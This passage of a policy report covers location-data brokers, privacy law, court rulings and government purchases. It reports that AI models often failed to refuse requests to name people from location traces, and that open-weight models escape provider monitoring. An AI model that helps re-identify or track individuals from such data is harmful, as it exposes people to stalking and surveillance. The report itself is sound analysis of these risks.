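But phones return home every night, and averaging 60 noisy positions from the same home lets a buyer locate it to within about 140 metres, because the random errors mostly cancel. The guarantee also weakens as points accumulate, with the factor for the two houses rising from 1.2 for one point to about 160,000 for 60. Mishra and colleagues applied noise with a 1-kilometre radius to the Japanese data, and the density of points still matched Nagoya better than any other city. The error in locating people's homes grew only to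 a limited extent.

They also tested a method that sometimes replaces a person's true grid square with a random one. The Japanese grid has 40,000 squares. At ε = 1, a fairly strong privacy guarantee, only about one record in 15,000 would keep its true square. Keeping half of the records true would require an ε of about 10.6, at which a published square would be about 40,000 times more likely to come from someone who was really there than from someone in any other given square. In all three methods the researchers tried, the settings that protected people ruined the data for analysis.

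Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when a publisher releases only totals. Noise of about one phone can hide whether a particular person was in a square at 8 am, and it would make little difference to a transport planner counting 5,000 commuters. Protecting someone's whole history takes more noise. A person in the Japanese data could appear in 3,600 half-hour counts over 75 days, so the simplest method would need noise of about 3,600 phones in each count. More refined methods need considerably less.

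Planners and epidemiologists could often work with such totals, but customers of a product like Webloc need records of individual phones. A broker that added enough noise to protect people would therefore have nothing to sell those customers.

### At the AI model

The large AI companies generally forbid covert tracking of individuals in their usage policies and train their models to refuse some requests, but the evidence so far suggests that refusals are unreliable. Thees and colleagues ran the Swiss experiment on a commercial Anthropic model, and its safeguards did not stop it from naming people. They have not published their instructions to the model, so it is unclear whether they told it that the volunteers had consented. They caution that their results depend on the safety filters of the versions they used, and a newer model could refuse more often. In tests by Ko and colleagues, GPT-5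 only sometimes refused to find a named person in location records, and Claude 4.5 never refused.

A model has difficulty judging a single request because a delivery company and a stalker may both ask who lives at an address. The provider can judge more easily because it can keep logs and see that one account has submitted hundreds of location traces. It can then close the account and publish a threat report, as AI companies do for other kinds of misuse.

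In 2021 Meta banned Cobwebs, the original developer of Webloc, from its platforms. According to Citizen Lab, Meta reported that accounts run by Cobwebs' customers had tricked people into revealing information, with "frequent targeting of activists, opposition politicians and government officials". Cobwebs called the report false. The ban may have made such deception harder on Facebook, but it did not affect the purchased location data that Webloc uses. ICE licensed Webloc in 2025.

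A buyer can avoid a provider's checks by running an open-weight model on its own computers. This leaves no log at any AI company, so detection methods that rely on a provider's logs would fail. Open-weight models were among the best in Wen and Li's tests, and Thees and colleagues expect that such models could plausibly handle the structured steps of their system on ordinary hardware. The agents would still need to look people up, and websites' limits on automated access apply whichever model they use.

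### Which measures would stop the most

The table ranks the measures by how much of each use they would stop if everyone concerned adopted them.

| Measure | Following a known phone | Finding the phones in a place | Aiming ads at one phone | Naming a phone's owner | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones withhold the advertising ID and exact location by default | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Apple for both, Android for location |
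| Exchanges remove identifiers | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Google, mostly on request |
| Exchanges coarsen location | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Google |
| Brokers add strong noise | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Brokers have little reason to |
| Exchanges vet bidders and send to fewer | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Slightly | Google audits some bidders |
| AI companies refuse and monitor | No | No | No | Partly | The large providers |

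The measures at exchanges rank below those on the phone mainly because SDKs bypass the auction. This ranking is a judgement, since only Apple's prompt has a measured effect on a large population. The prompt also protects people who do nothing, because an app can't get the advertising ID without the user's permission, whereas Google's control leaves people exposed unless they use it.

Phones can't withhold exact location from every app, because some apps need it. A weather app could work with an approximate position, but a navigation app could not. Once an app has the exact position, the phone can't control where the app's developer sends it, and only contracts and the law restrict what happens to the data.

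## Rules on selling and broadcasting the data

Mobilewalla, a data broker in the US state of Georgia, had contracts with ad exchanges that forbade it to keep data from auctions it lost or to use auction data for anything but advertising. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, a complaint announced in December 2024, the company broke both rules for years.

The US has no comprehensive federal privacy law, so the FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC had never before applied this test to the collection of auction data.

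### The Mobilewalla case

Mobilewalla estimated that it had collected more than 2 billion advertising IDs between January 2018 and June 2020, according to the FTC's complaint. One person can have several IDs, so the number of people must be smaller. EFF writes that the company collected data on over a billion people, which is a plausible guess, but the complaint counts only IDs. Only about a quarter of the IDs, or just over 500 million by the FTC's count, came with a precise location.

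Mobilewalla itself also estimated that 60% of the data from the same two and a half years came from auctions. The company kept collecting data afterwards, obtaining locations for more than 183 million devices in 2021 and over 10 million in early 2022, until news outlets exposed the practice.

Some of Mobilewalla's customers were not advertisers. One wanted to hire nurses away from a competitor, so Mobilewalla searched for phones at the nurses' homes and at certain healthcare centres. Another proposed tracing where people involved in a private lawsuit had been over the previous two years, including any visits to federal law enforcement offices. Mobilewalla also tried to track where union organisers went. A client once supplied a list of advertising IDs and received thousands of locations, along with the names of the apps that had revealed them, including Grindr.

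For data it bought from other brokers, Mobilewalla relied on its suppliers to get people's consent. It typically checked the privacy notices of three to five apps, and only once, even when a supplier collected data from thousands of apps. An employee wrote "This deal is dead" when a potential client asked for specific consent from US consumers.

Mobilewalla settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the order became final in January 2025. The FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) sets out its terms, which last 20 years:

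- Mobilewalla may not collect or keep data from ad auctions for any purpose except taking part in them.
- It may not sell or use location data from sensitive places such as clinics, churches, union offices, protests and military sites.
- It may not sell location data that could reveal where a person lives.
- It must confirm that people consented to the data it gets from suppliers.
- It must delete its old location data, and tell customers to do so, unless it has a record of consent or makes the data non-sensitive.

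The first term may cover even auctions that Mobilewalla won, according to Alan Chapell, a lawyer for advertising companies quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data*. The ban on revealing homes is probably the best protection against re-identification, because most identifications have relied on where a phone was at night.

The limits on location data apply only to positions that place someone within a radius of 1,850 feet, an area of almost exactly one square kilometre. Google's two-decimal coordinates locate someone to a square of roughly that size, so a broker that received nothing more precise would be near the threshold for these limits.

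Each violation of the order could cost Mobilewalla up to $51,744. But the order does not bind other companies, and because Mobilewalla settled, no court has decided whether keeping data from lost auctions is illegal.

### The disagreement inside the FTC

The commissioners voted 4–1 for the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2024) accepted that Mobilewalla might have broken its contracts with the exchanges. But she argued that collecting data does not by itself injure anyone, so the FTC could act only against a later sale or disclosure that caused injury. She also thought the majority had ignored the benefits of keeping data, such as ads better suited to each person.

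Khan (2024), in *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan*, replied that a federal court had already accepted loss of privacy as an injury in the Kochava case, and that Mobilewalla had sold the auction data as well as collected it. The second point answers much of Holyoak's objection in this case, but the FTC could not use it against a company that only stored bid requests.

The strongest evidence against Holyoak's position came a month later with news of the Gravy Analytics breach. According to EFF, Mobilewalla had sold auction data to Gravy. The data could not have been stolen if nobody had stored it, but the FTC would still have to show that a particular company's archive was likely to cause harm.

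Andrew Ferguson's view matters most now because he became FTC chair in January 2025. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he supported the auction charge because the exchanges' contracts had protected consumers as well as the exchanges. He opposed the charge over sorting people into sensitive groups, comparing a broker to a private investigator who watches someone enter a church and draws conclusions. He argued that the law restricts how an investigator gathers facts, but not what the investigator infers from them.

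The comparison works well for a broker hired to follow one person from now on. But an investigator cannot go back and follow someone through the past two years, or watch everyone who attended a rally and decide later whom to look into, and Mobilewalla offered both. Ferguson would answer that people must have consented to the collection. He and Khan differ less on consent than it seems, since both thought Mobilewalla's checks for it were inadequate. But Khan doubted that notices and consent could protect people who have never heard of the broker, while Ferguson thinks they can if companies are open about what they collect.

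### Other FTC cases

| Company | FTC action | Allegation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochava | August 2022 | Sold data that could trace people to clinics and other sensitive places | Settlement filed in court, May 2026 |
| X-Mode | January 2024 | Sold raw location data | Settled |
| InMarket | January 2024 | Sold precise location data | Settled |
| Gravy Analytics and Venntel | December 2024 | Sold sensitive location data and used data without verified consent | Final order, January 2025 |
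| Mobilewalla | December 2024 | Much the same, and kept auction data | Final order, January 2025 |

The FTC charged only Mobilewalla over auction data. ICCL's *FTC acts against RTB company Mobilewalla* (2024) overstates what happened by describing the FTC as ordering several firms to stop collecting this data.

The FTC reported that Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from around a billion devices. The FTC's order against Gravy resembles Mobilewalla's, but it still allows Gravy and Venntel to sell sensitive location data in limited circumstances involving national security or law enforcement (FTC, 2025). Mobilewalla's chief executive had told the Senate that some of his company's data reached law enforcement through Venntel.

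Kochava, a marketing analytics company, was the only one to fight the FTC in court. A judge dismissed the agency's first complaint in May 2023 but let a revised one proceed in February 2024, accepting that an invasion of privacy can count as substantial injury. Under its settlement with the agency, Kochava may sell sensitive location data only if it deals directly with the person, has their express consent and uses the data to provide a service they asked for.

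The Kochava settlement's terms are weaker than those of earlier settlements. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* (2026) compares them with X-Mode's. Kochava's list of sensitive places drops union offices, prisons and services for immigrants, but adds military and federal law enforcement sites. The article also says schools and childcare were dropped, but the text it quotes still covers them. X-Mode could not use sensitive location data in its own products or keep data indefinitely. Kochava's order has neither ban and lasts ten years instead of the usual 20.

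These changes fit Ferguson's 2024 objections. He called the retention rule empty because a company that sells data could always claim that some future buyer might want it. He was probably right that a schedule written by the broker itself would achieve little, but removing the ban on indefinite storage weakens the rule further.

In the invented example of the office worker's Tuesday, a filter for sensitive places would have removed the clinic but left her home and office, which could identify her. Stephanie Nguyen and her co-authors similarly argue in the Yale journal that a stalker needs to know only a victim's routine.

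### Foreign buyers

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 prohibits data brokers from giving China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or companies those countries control, access to Americans' sensitive personal data. The act covers 17 kinds of data, including precise location and military service, according to *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Data Brokers on PADFA Compliance* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The FTC enforces the act and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

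EPIC and ICCL Enforce filed the first complaint under the act, against Google, in January 2025. Their case depends on whether an ad exchange is a data broker. The act defines a data broker as a company that provides data in return for something of value, when it did not collect the data directly from the people concerned and the recipient is not its service provider. The groups argue that Google fits this definition because websites and apps supply much of the data and bidders use it for their own purposes. They also note that Google scrambles phones' advertising IDs in bid requests but gives bidders instructions for recovering them.

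By June 2025 the FTC had not answered requests to confirm that it was investigating, according to EPIC's *Yes, Your TV Is Probably Spying on You* (2025). In February 2026 the FTC sent warning letters to 13 brokers, which it did not name. The published template of the letter concerns companies that offered data on who serves in the armed forces. It does not allege any violation of the law or settle whether the act applies to auctions.

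The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since 8 April 2025, covers advertising more explicitly. PPC Land's *Google sued over RTB data transfers to Baidu, ByteDance and Temu* (2026) describes two of the rule's own examples of prohibited transfers. In one, a US app gives the IP addresses and advertising IDs of more than 100,000 Americans to an ad exchange based in a country of concern, such as China. In the other, a US exchange receives the same data and passes it to advertisers headquartered there. For identifiers like these, the rule applies once a company has transferred data on 100,000 people within 12 months, a threshold that a large exchange could reach in minutes.

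A private plaintiff, Nicole McGrath of New Hampshire, is trying to use the rule against Google. Her class action, filed in February 2026, alleges that Google sent browsing data to ad businesses linked to ByteDance, Baidu and Temu. One of the businesses is a US subsidiary and another's parent company lists its main offices in Ireland, so the case could depend on whether they count as foreign-controlled. McGrath's lawyers also cite a 2016 internal Google document that describes auditing buyers' use of the data as "tough because we mostly send data, not ingest". Google had not responded when PPC Land reported the suit.

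Both measures depend on the seller knowing who the real buyer is. Mike Yeagley's suppliers did not necessarily know that their data was going to the US military, and a Russian or Iranian buyer could similarly hide behind a company in a friendly country. EPIC and ICCL Enforce argue that even if Google sent requests only to US companies, the data would eventually reach foreign governments, because Google cannot control it after broadcasting it. If so, the remedy is to include less data in the requests.

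### State bans and California's deletion system

Several states have gone further than the FTC by banning the sale of precise location data, with limited exceptions, whether or not the place is sensitive. Maryland's ban took effect in October 2025 and Oregon's in January 2026. Virginia enacted one in April 2026, and Connecticut was the latest when the law firm Proskauer published *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* in June 2026. Proskauer thinks state laws had already pushed the market past the terms of the Kochava settlement.

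A ban on selling data may not cover ad auctions. Bidders pay only for the ads they win, but losing bidders also receive the data, so an exchange could argue that it has not sold them location data. The federal act on foreign adversaries avoids part of this problem because it also covers providing access to data.

State bans are also hard to obey. To follow Virginia's, a broker has to know which phones belong to Virginians, and the usual way to find out is to check where each phone is at night. A broker could instead discard every position recorded in Virginia, but the data would still include residents' positions in other states. A national rule would be simpler to follow, and *It Is Time to Ban the Sale of Precise Geolocation* (Uren, 2026) treats the state bans as only a start.

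California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform lets a resident send one verified deletion request to every data broker registered with the state. Brokers had to begin processing requests in August 2026. Connecticut must open a similar portal by July 2028.

The system spares people from contacting hundreds of companies one by one, but a broker can delete only the data it can match to a person. A file of advertising IDs contains no names, so a person would have to supply their phone's ID, and anything recorded under an earlier ID might survive. Companies that fail to register as required never receive the request. Like Google's RTB Control, the system protects only the people who use it.

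### Europe's stricter law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and gives location data and online identifiers as examples of what can identify someone. A bid request with an advertising ID and a position therefore generally qualifies, even if the bidder doesn't know whose phone it is, since another company may hold the name.

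A company needs a legal basis to handle personal data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded in a 2022 paper that only prior consent could justify RTB, but that companies might find it impossible to tell people clearly enough where their data would go. Consent given without that information is not valid.

The industry's solution is the Transparency and Consent Framework, run by the trade body IAB Europe. It is behind many of the pop-ups on European websites. The framework turns a visitor's choices into a short code, sent with the bid request, that shows each recipient what the person allegedly agreed to.

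In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority found that the framework broke the GDPR and fined IAB Europe €250,000. IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian appeal court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in March 2024 (case C-604/22). The judges held that the code is personal data if someone can reasonably link it to an identifier such as an IP address. They also held that IAB Europe shares responsibility for how companies create and use the code, though not automatically for what those companies do with people's data afterwards.

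On 14 May 2025, the Belgian court annulled the authority's ruling on procedural grounds, but it reached similar conclusions about the code and upheld the fine. It did not hold IAB Europe responsible for the auctions themselves. ICCL's *RTB online ad auctions* calls this a landmark decision against the framework. That is fair with respect to the pop-ups, but the decision did not require any exchange to stop sending bid requests.

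The trade has continued partly because each website, exchange and bidder is responsible for its own handling of the data, so a regulator has to build a case against each one. Google's main European regulator is the Irish Data Protection Commission, because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin, and ICCL is suing the commission for failing to investigate RTB. Successful cases can take years, as the Norwegian one against Grindr did.

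Brokers are also often outside Europe, like the US companies whose files reached *L'Echo* and the first German team. Europe has required a legal basis for this data since 2018, so these files are good evidence that a strong consent rule does not stop the trade without much stronger enforcement.

### Proposals to ban the sale or the ads

Uren proposes banning the sale of precise location data on national security grounds. He argues that if American police can use the data to find a cigarette thief, a foreign intelligence service can use it to find Americans. He considers the investigative uses valuable but wants proper authorisation for them.

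A national ban would most affect companies that buy and resell traces, along with buyers like the Denver group and products like Fog Reveal and Locate X that appear to have depended on those companies. It would have less effect on Discover-Tech and the maker of Patternz, which got data by taking part in auctions and needed no seller, and almost none on an ad buyer like Vines. Brokers could also sell conclusions instead of positions, such as a list of people who attended a rally, unless lawmakers covered those as well. Ferguson would agree with the ban's supporters on this point, because he thinks conclusions drawn from personal data should need the same consent as the data itself.

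EFF wants to ban ads based on people's online activity. Advertisers could still choose the page or app, so a running-shoe company could advertise beside an article on marathons. Exchanges would then have little reason to send out advertising IDs. Bidders that a sales ban misses would stop receiving those IDs, and Vines's method would fail without an ID to target. But a weather app could still sell its users' locations through an SDK to a broker outside advertising, so the two bans would work better together than either would alone.

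Defenders of the current system point to user consent and to the services that advertising funds. Ferguson describes personal data as part, and often all, of the price of a free app, and says users should be able to accept or refuse that price after a clear explanation. This argument may be reasonable for the app itself, but it is much less convincing for the third or fourth company that gets the data, as Mobilewalla's checks and the European pop-ups illustrate. Some location companies follow voluntary standards from the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group. Since 2022 these standards have restricted the sale of data tied to sensitive places, but brokers can avoid them by not joining.

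The argument about money is stronger. According to AdExchanger's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief*, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the FTC, said free online services depend on "the free flow of consumer data". EFF partly supports him in its own case by pointing out that requests with more personal data attract higher bids. Without that data, websites would probably earn less per ad, at least at first. The loss might be smaller than it is for a single site that removes identifiers today, because advertisers could no longer move their spending to competitors that still offer identifiers.

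Banning the sale of precise location should cost much less. Google, which runs the largest ad business on the web, says it never uses GPS positions in its auctions. Shops that want to reach people on their street would lose something, and so would companies that sell foot-traffic reports. Totals with added noise could still serve many of the customers for those reports.

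## Rules on government purchases, and the dispute over using AI on the data

American police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's movements, yet federal agencies have bought similar records from brokers without asking a judge. Critics call this the data broker loophole. Whether it is lawful depends in particular on whether buying a record counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable government searches.

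### What the Supreme Court has decided about phone records

In the 1970s the Supreme Court ruled that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company, such as the cheques they deposit at a bank or the numbers they dial on a telephone. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Police investigating a string of robberies had ordered phone companies to hand over records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search, which normally requires a warrant, because they reveal so much about someone's life and a phone produces them automatically. It did not decide whether a shorter period would be protected. Articles about the case often mention the 127 days of records one company handed over, but the Court based its holding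 on the seven days police had ordered from another.

In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court extended the protection to much shorter periods. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant that required Google to search Location History, a service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first gave them records without names for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. The police then got two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

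Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the nine justices, held that the police carried out a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to reveal much. Kagan answered that even a brief record can expose a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and that the Fourth Amendment applies however little the police obtain. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that it was a search, but on the ground that the records were Chatrie's property. The other three justices dissented. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

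| | Cell-tower records (*Carpenter*) | Google Location History (*Chatrie*) | Brokers' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | An area of 0.3 to 10 square kilometres | About 20 metres | A few metres to a whole city |
| Positions per day | 101 | About 720 | About seven in the sample *L'Echo* received |
| How the government got it | Court order | Warrant | Purchase |
| Is getting it a search? | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

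Brokers' data can be as precise as Google's was, but it is much patchier. Under *Carpenter* alone, the government could have argued that seven positions a day fall well short of a full record of someone's movements. That argument is now much weaker because the Court refused to set a minimum.

### Whether buying the data is a search

Neither case settles the matter, because in both the government forced a company to produce the records. Resch, writing in the magazine *Criminal Legal News* (*Surveillance for Sale*), found no court that had squarely decided whether the law treats buying records differently.

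Federal agencies interpret *Carpenter* as covering only records the government compels a company to produce, not data it buys, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. There is a reasonable case for this. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so a broker may collect data and choose whom to sell it to. An advertiser can buy the same file, as the Denver group did. The Court has also let police examine things any member of the public could have looked at, such as rubbish left at the kerb.

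Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, compares the purchases to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. The comparison illustrates well that paying one person can't remove another person's rights. But it treats buying the data as an intrusion on those rights, which the government disputes. Police who use the key enter the tenant's home, whereas an agency that buys a file receives records the broker already had.

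A better reply comes from the reasoning in *Chatrie*. The government argued that Chatrie gave up his privacy by switching Location History on. Kagan rejected this, partly because Google's prompt did not tell users how often or how precisely Google would record their location, or that it might give the data to the government. Someone who lets a weather app use their location is in much the same position, and has even less reason to expect the data to end up with a broker they have never heard of. The lack of names in the data doesn't clearly help the government either. Google's first two sets of records had no names, and Kagan described all three stages as steps in a search.

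Both sides can quote her opinion. Early on, she writes that police intrude on people's privacy when they "demand the information". At the end, she writes that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" historical phone location data. A purchase is a form of access but not a demand. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito read the majority as requiring a warrant every time police access phone location data from a third party, which would seem to include buying it. But dissenting justices often describe a ruling as broadly as they can to criticise it, and lower courts need not adopt Alito's reading.

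Gorsuch's approach might be less useful to people whose data a broker holds. He treated Location History as Chatrie's property because Google's terms called it the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it. A person has no such account with a broker. Kagan also mentioned that users treat Location History as a personal journal, but only as an additional reason. *Carpenter* protected cell-tower records even though most customers did not know they existed.

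Resch thinks *Chatrie* makes the purchases harder to defend, and that seems right. If two hours of records from Google are protected, it is hard to explain why a year of similar records from a broker is not. The government could still win, since to rule against it the Court would have to apply the Fourth Amendment to a voluntary sale.

### Why a ruling may be slow to come

A defendant can challenge a data purchase only after learning about it, and the restaurant owner in the Arizona tunnel case may never have learned. Someone an agency watches but never charges has no trial at which to object.

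Even a successful challenge might not help the person who brings it. Courts can admit evidence from an unlawful search if the police reasonably believed they were acting lawfully, and most of the appeals judges in Chatrie's case thought this exception applied. Alito put Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence thrown out at "virtually zero". Agencies that bought data on their lawyers' advice would presumably make a similar argument.

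Meanwhile, the police have lost the main source of the data at issue in *Chatrie*. In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer warrants like the one in Virginia. It received more than 11,000 such warrants in 2020. Investigators who want to know which phones were near a crime scene now have more reason to buy location data, as the Tucson police did when investigating cigarette thefts.

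### Bills in Congress and the fight over Section 702

Congress could close the loophole without waiting for the Court. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the military, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The House passed it in 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. The bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act would also require warrants for purchases. It was still pending in July 2026, according to Just Security, and neither bill had become law by early December. Unpassed bills expire when a new Congress begins in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

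*Chatrie* probably strengthened such a bill, because the Court now protects phone location data however short the period. A ban on buying data that the government would otherwise need a warrant to get should therefore cover an afternoon of locations as well as a month.

Most of this year's debate centered on a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies require US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Section 702 does not govern purchases from brokers, but it needed renewing in 2026. Because the agencies badly wanted it renewed, reformers hoped to attach a ban on warrantless purchases to the renewal.

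Their plan and the renewal both failed. After several short extensions, the law lapsed on 12 June, but collection continues because the surveillance court approved a year of it in March. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that it can run until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the news site anoni.net.

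Supporters of the law have since tried to renew it before the new Congress meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports Senator Mike Rounds's description of a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Democrats won seats in both chambers in the November midterms. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, supports Section 702 and wants to act quickly because he thinks Congress would pass "a very different 702" next year. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner is also pushing for a vote this year.

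On 12 November, more than 25 civil-society groups wrote to oppose the plan. They want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages and an end to the data broker loophole. Congress could grant the warrant requirement without restricting government purchases of data. The defence bill's contents were unsettled on 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported no decision by 4 December.

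The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702, but it hasn't published a comparable figure for purchased data. It also hasn't published how often officials look at Americans' records in purchased data. For Section 702, the FBI reports that it searched the data for Americans 119,383 times in 2022 and 7,413 times in 2025. The 2025 figure was about a third higher than the year before, which ODNI described as a slight increase. Anyone can dispute that description because the numbers are public. ODNI's own advisers couldn't establish how much data the agencies were buying, let alone how often anyone searched it.

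*Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the lapse of Section 702 gives Congress time to fix the loopholes because no deadline is forcing it to renew the law unchanged. That is true, but the deadline also gave reformers their leverage. If the defence bill restores Section 702 as it was, they will lose that leverage until the next expiry date.

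In 2025 Montana became the first state to bar its own agencies from buying precise location data and other sensitive records that they would normally need a court's approval to obtain. A state can't impose such a rule on federal agencies, so ICE and the FBI could still buy data about people in Montana.

### The agencies' own rules, and what AI adds

Without a statute, the main limits on the intelligence agencies' purchases are the ones they set themselves. A 2024 policy framework for commercially available information calls for extra protection of sensitive data but doesn't list location data as sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset is sensitive by asking if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information or reveals more than a minimal amount about their "pattern of life" over an extended period. The agency also chooses which safeguards to apply.

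These tests depend on what analysts can get out of a dataset, and AI changes that. A file with seven positions a day for a million phones might look like noise to an analyst. Agents like those in the Swiss experiment could suggest names for many of the phones, and the file would then reveal those people's patterns of life. An agency that classified the file under these tests before it had such tools might see no reason to reassess it.

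Just Security makes a related argument about how analysts can search data. Older software linked databases through shared details such as a phone number. ICE, for instance, has used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to connect people across government and commercial records. A language model can also work from what people wrote, and an analyst can ask it open-ended questions, such as who in a dataset is likely to join a protest. With location data, this matters less for finding the phones, since the advertising ID already links their records, than for combining those records with social media posts and other purchased data that do not carry the ID.

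Models also make confident mistakes, and analysts may trust them too much. Just Security points out that an analyst is more likely to be blamed for ignoring a warning that proves right than for acting on one that proves wrong. The people the Swiss system wrongly named would have little chance of correcting the record, because a person usually can't find out why they are on a watchlist.

So far, the dispute is mainly about what agencies could do. Just Security gives no example of a US agency running a language model over purchased location data, but it describes the data available to the military, which reportedly includes a database of internet traffic that grew by over 100 billion records a day.

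The rules on AI itself have become vaguer. In June 2026 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with its detailed framework. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how. A new framework was due in September.

### Government purchases under European law

The US debate is almost entirely about Americans, although brokers' files cover people all over the world. A warrant rule for Section 702 would not protect a foreigner's messages, and the bills on purchases were designed around the Fourth Amendment.

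European law applies to personal data however the government obtained it, so police must still follow the rules when they buy it. When police handle personal data for criminal investigations, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires a basis in law and a real need for the data. Sensitive data, such as records that reveal religion or sexual orientation, must be strictly necessary. Citizen Lab's point that an app user's consent is unlikely to cover government surveillance also applies here.

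The rules are weakest on national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. This matters most for Hungary's domestic intelligence service, the European customer for which Citizen Lab has the strongest evidence. The service must still respect the European Convention on Human Rights, but a person has to suspect surveillance before bringing a case.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

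In early 2026, the question of what the government may do with data it has bought became part of a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's Claude was running on the military's classified systems under terms that prohibited fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

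Press reports at the time said the Pentagon had wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk commercial data about Americans, which would explain why the surveillance clause mattered to both sides. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said no extra restriction was needed because law and policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. But the government doesn't regard buying data as mass surveillance. On that view, an analyst could ask a model to go through the movements of a million Americans without breaking any rule against mass surveillance. Amodei warned that the government can legally buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

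The disagreement was therefore partly about who would interpret Anthropic's clause, which prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans". If the Pentagon could decide what that phrase meant, it might have read the clause as allowing the same analysis.

Soon after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said banned mass domestic surveillance. After criticism, it announced in early March that the terms also ruled out deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired personal data. No federal statute bans this. Critics objected that the ban applies only to deliberate surveillance. An analyst might ask a model to look for foreign suspects in a file that also contains Americans, then argue that anything it revealed about the Americans was incidental. Agencies already collect Americans' messages incidentally under Section 702, and the FBI then searches them.

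In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. It described the purpose as "lawful operational use". It is unclear whether OpenAI's earlier terms carried over.

### The court rulings so far

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, and Anthropic sued.

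The courts have disagreed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

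Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The appeal is about whether the department could exclude a supplier, so a win for Anthropic would not make it illegal to analyze purchased data with someone else's model.

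### Whether a contract can do what a statute has not

The appeals court's reasoning creates a problem for any AI company that wants to enforce limits on how its models are used. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A company that can't see how a customer uses its model has to trust the customer to follow the terms. But if it keeps enough control to check, or to make the model refuse, the Pentagon may treat that control as a reason to exclude the company.

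Only the company and the government can enforce a contract between them. If an agency breached it by analyzing a person's movements, that person would have no claim and would probably never know. Even in ordinary commerce, Mobilewalla ignored its contracts with the ad exchanges for years before the FTC acted, and the FTC does not regulate the Pentagon.

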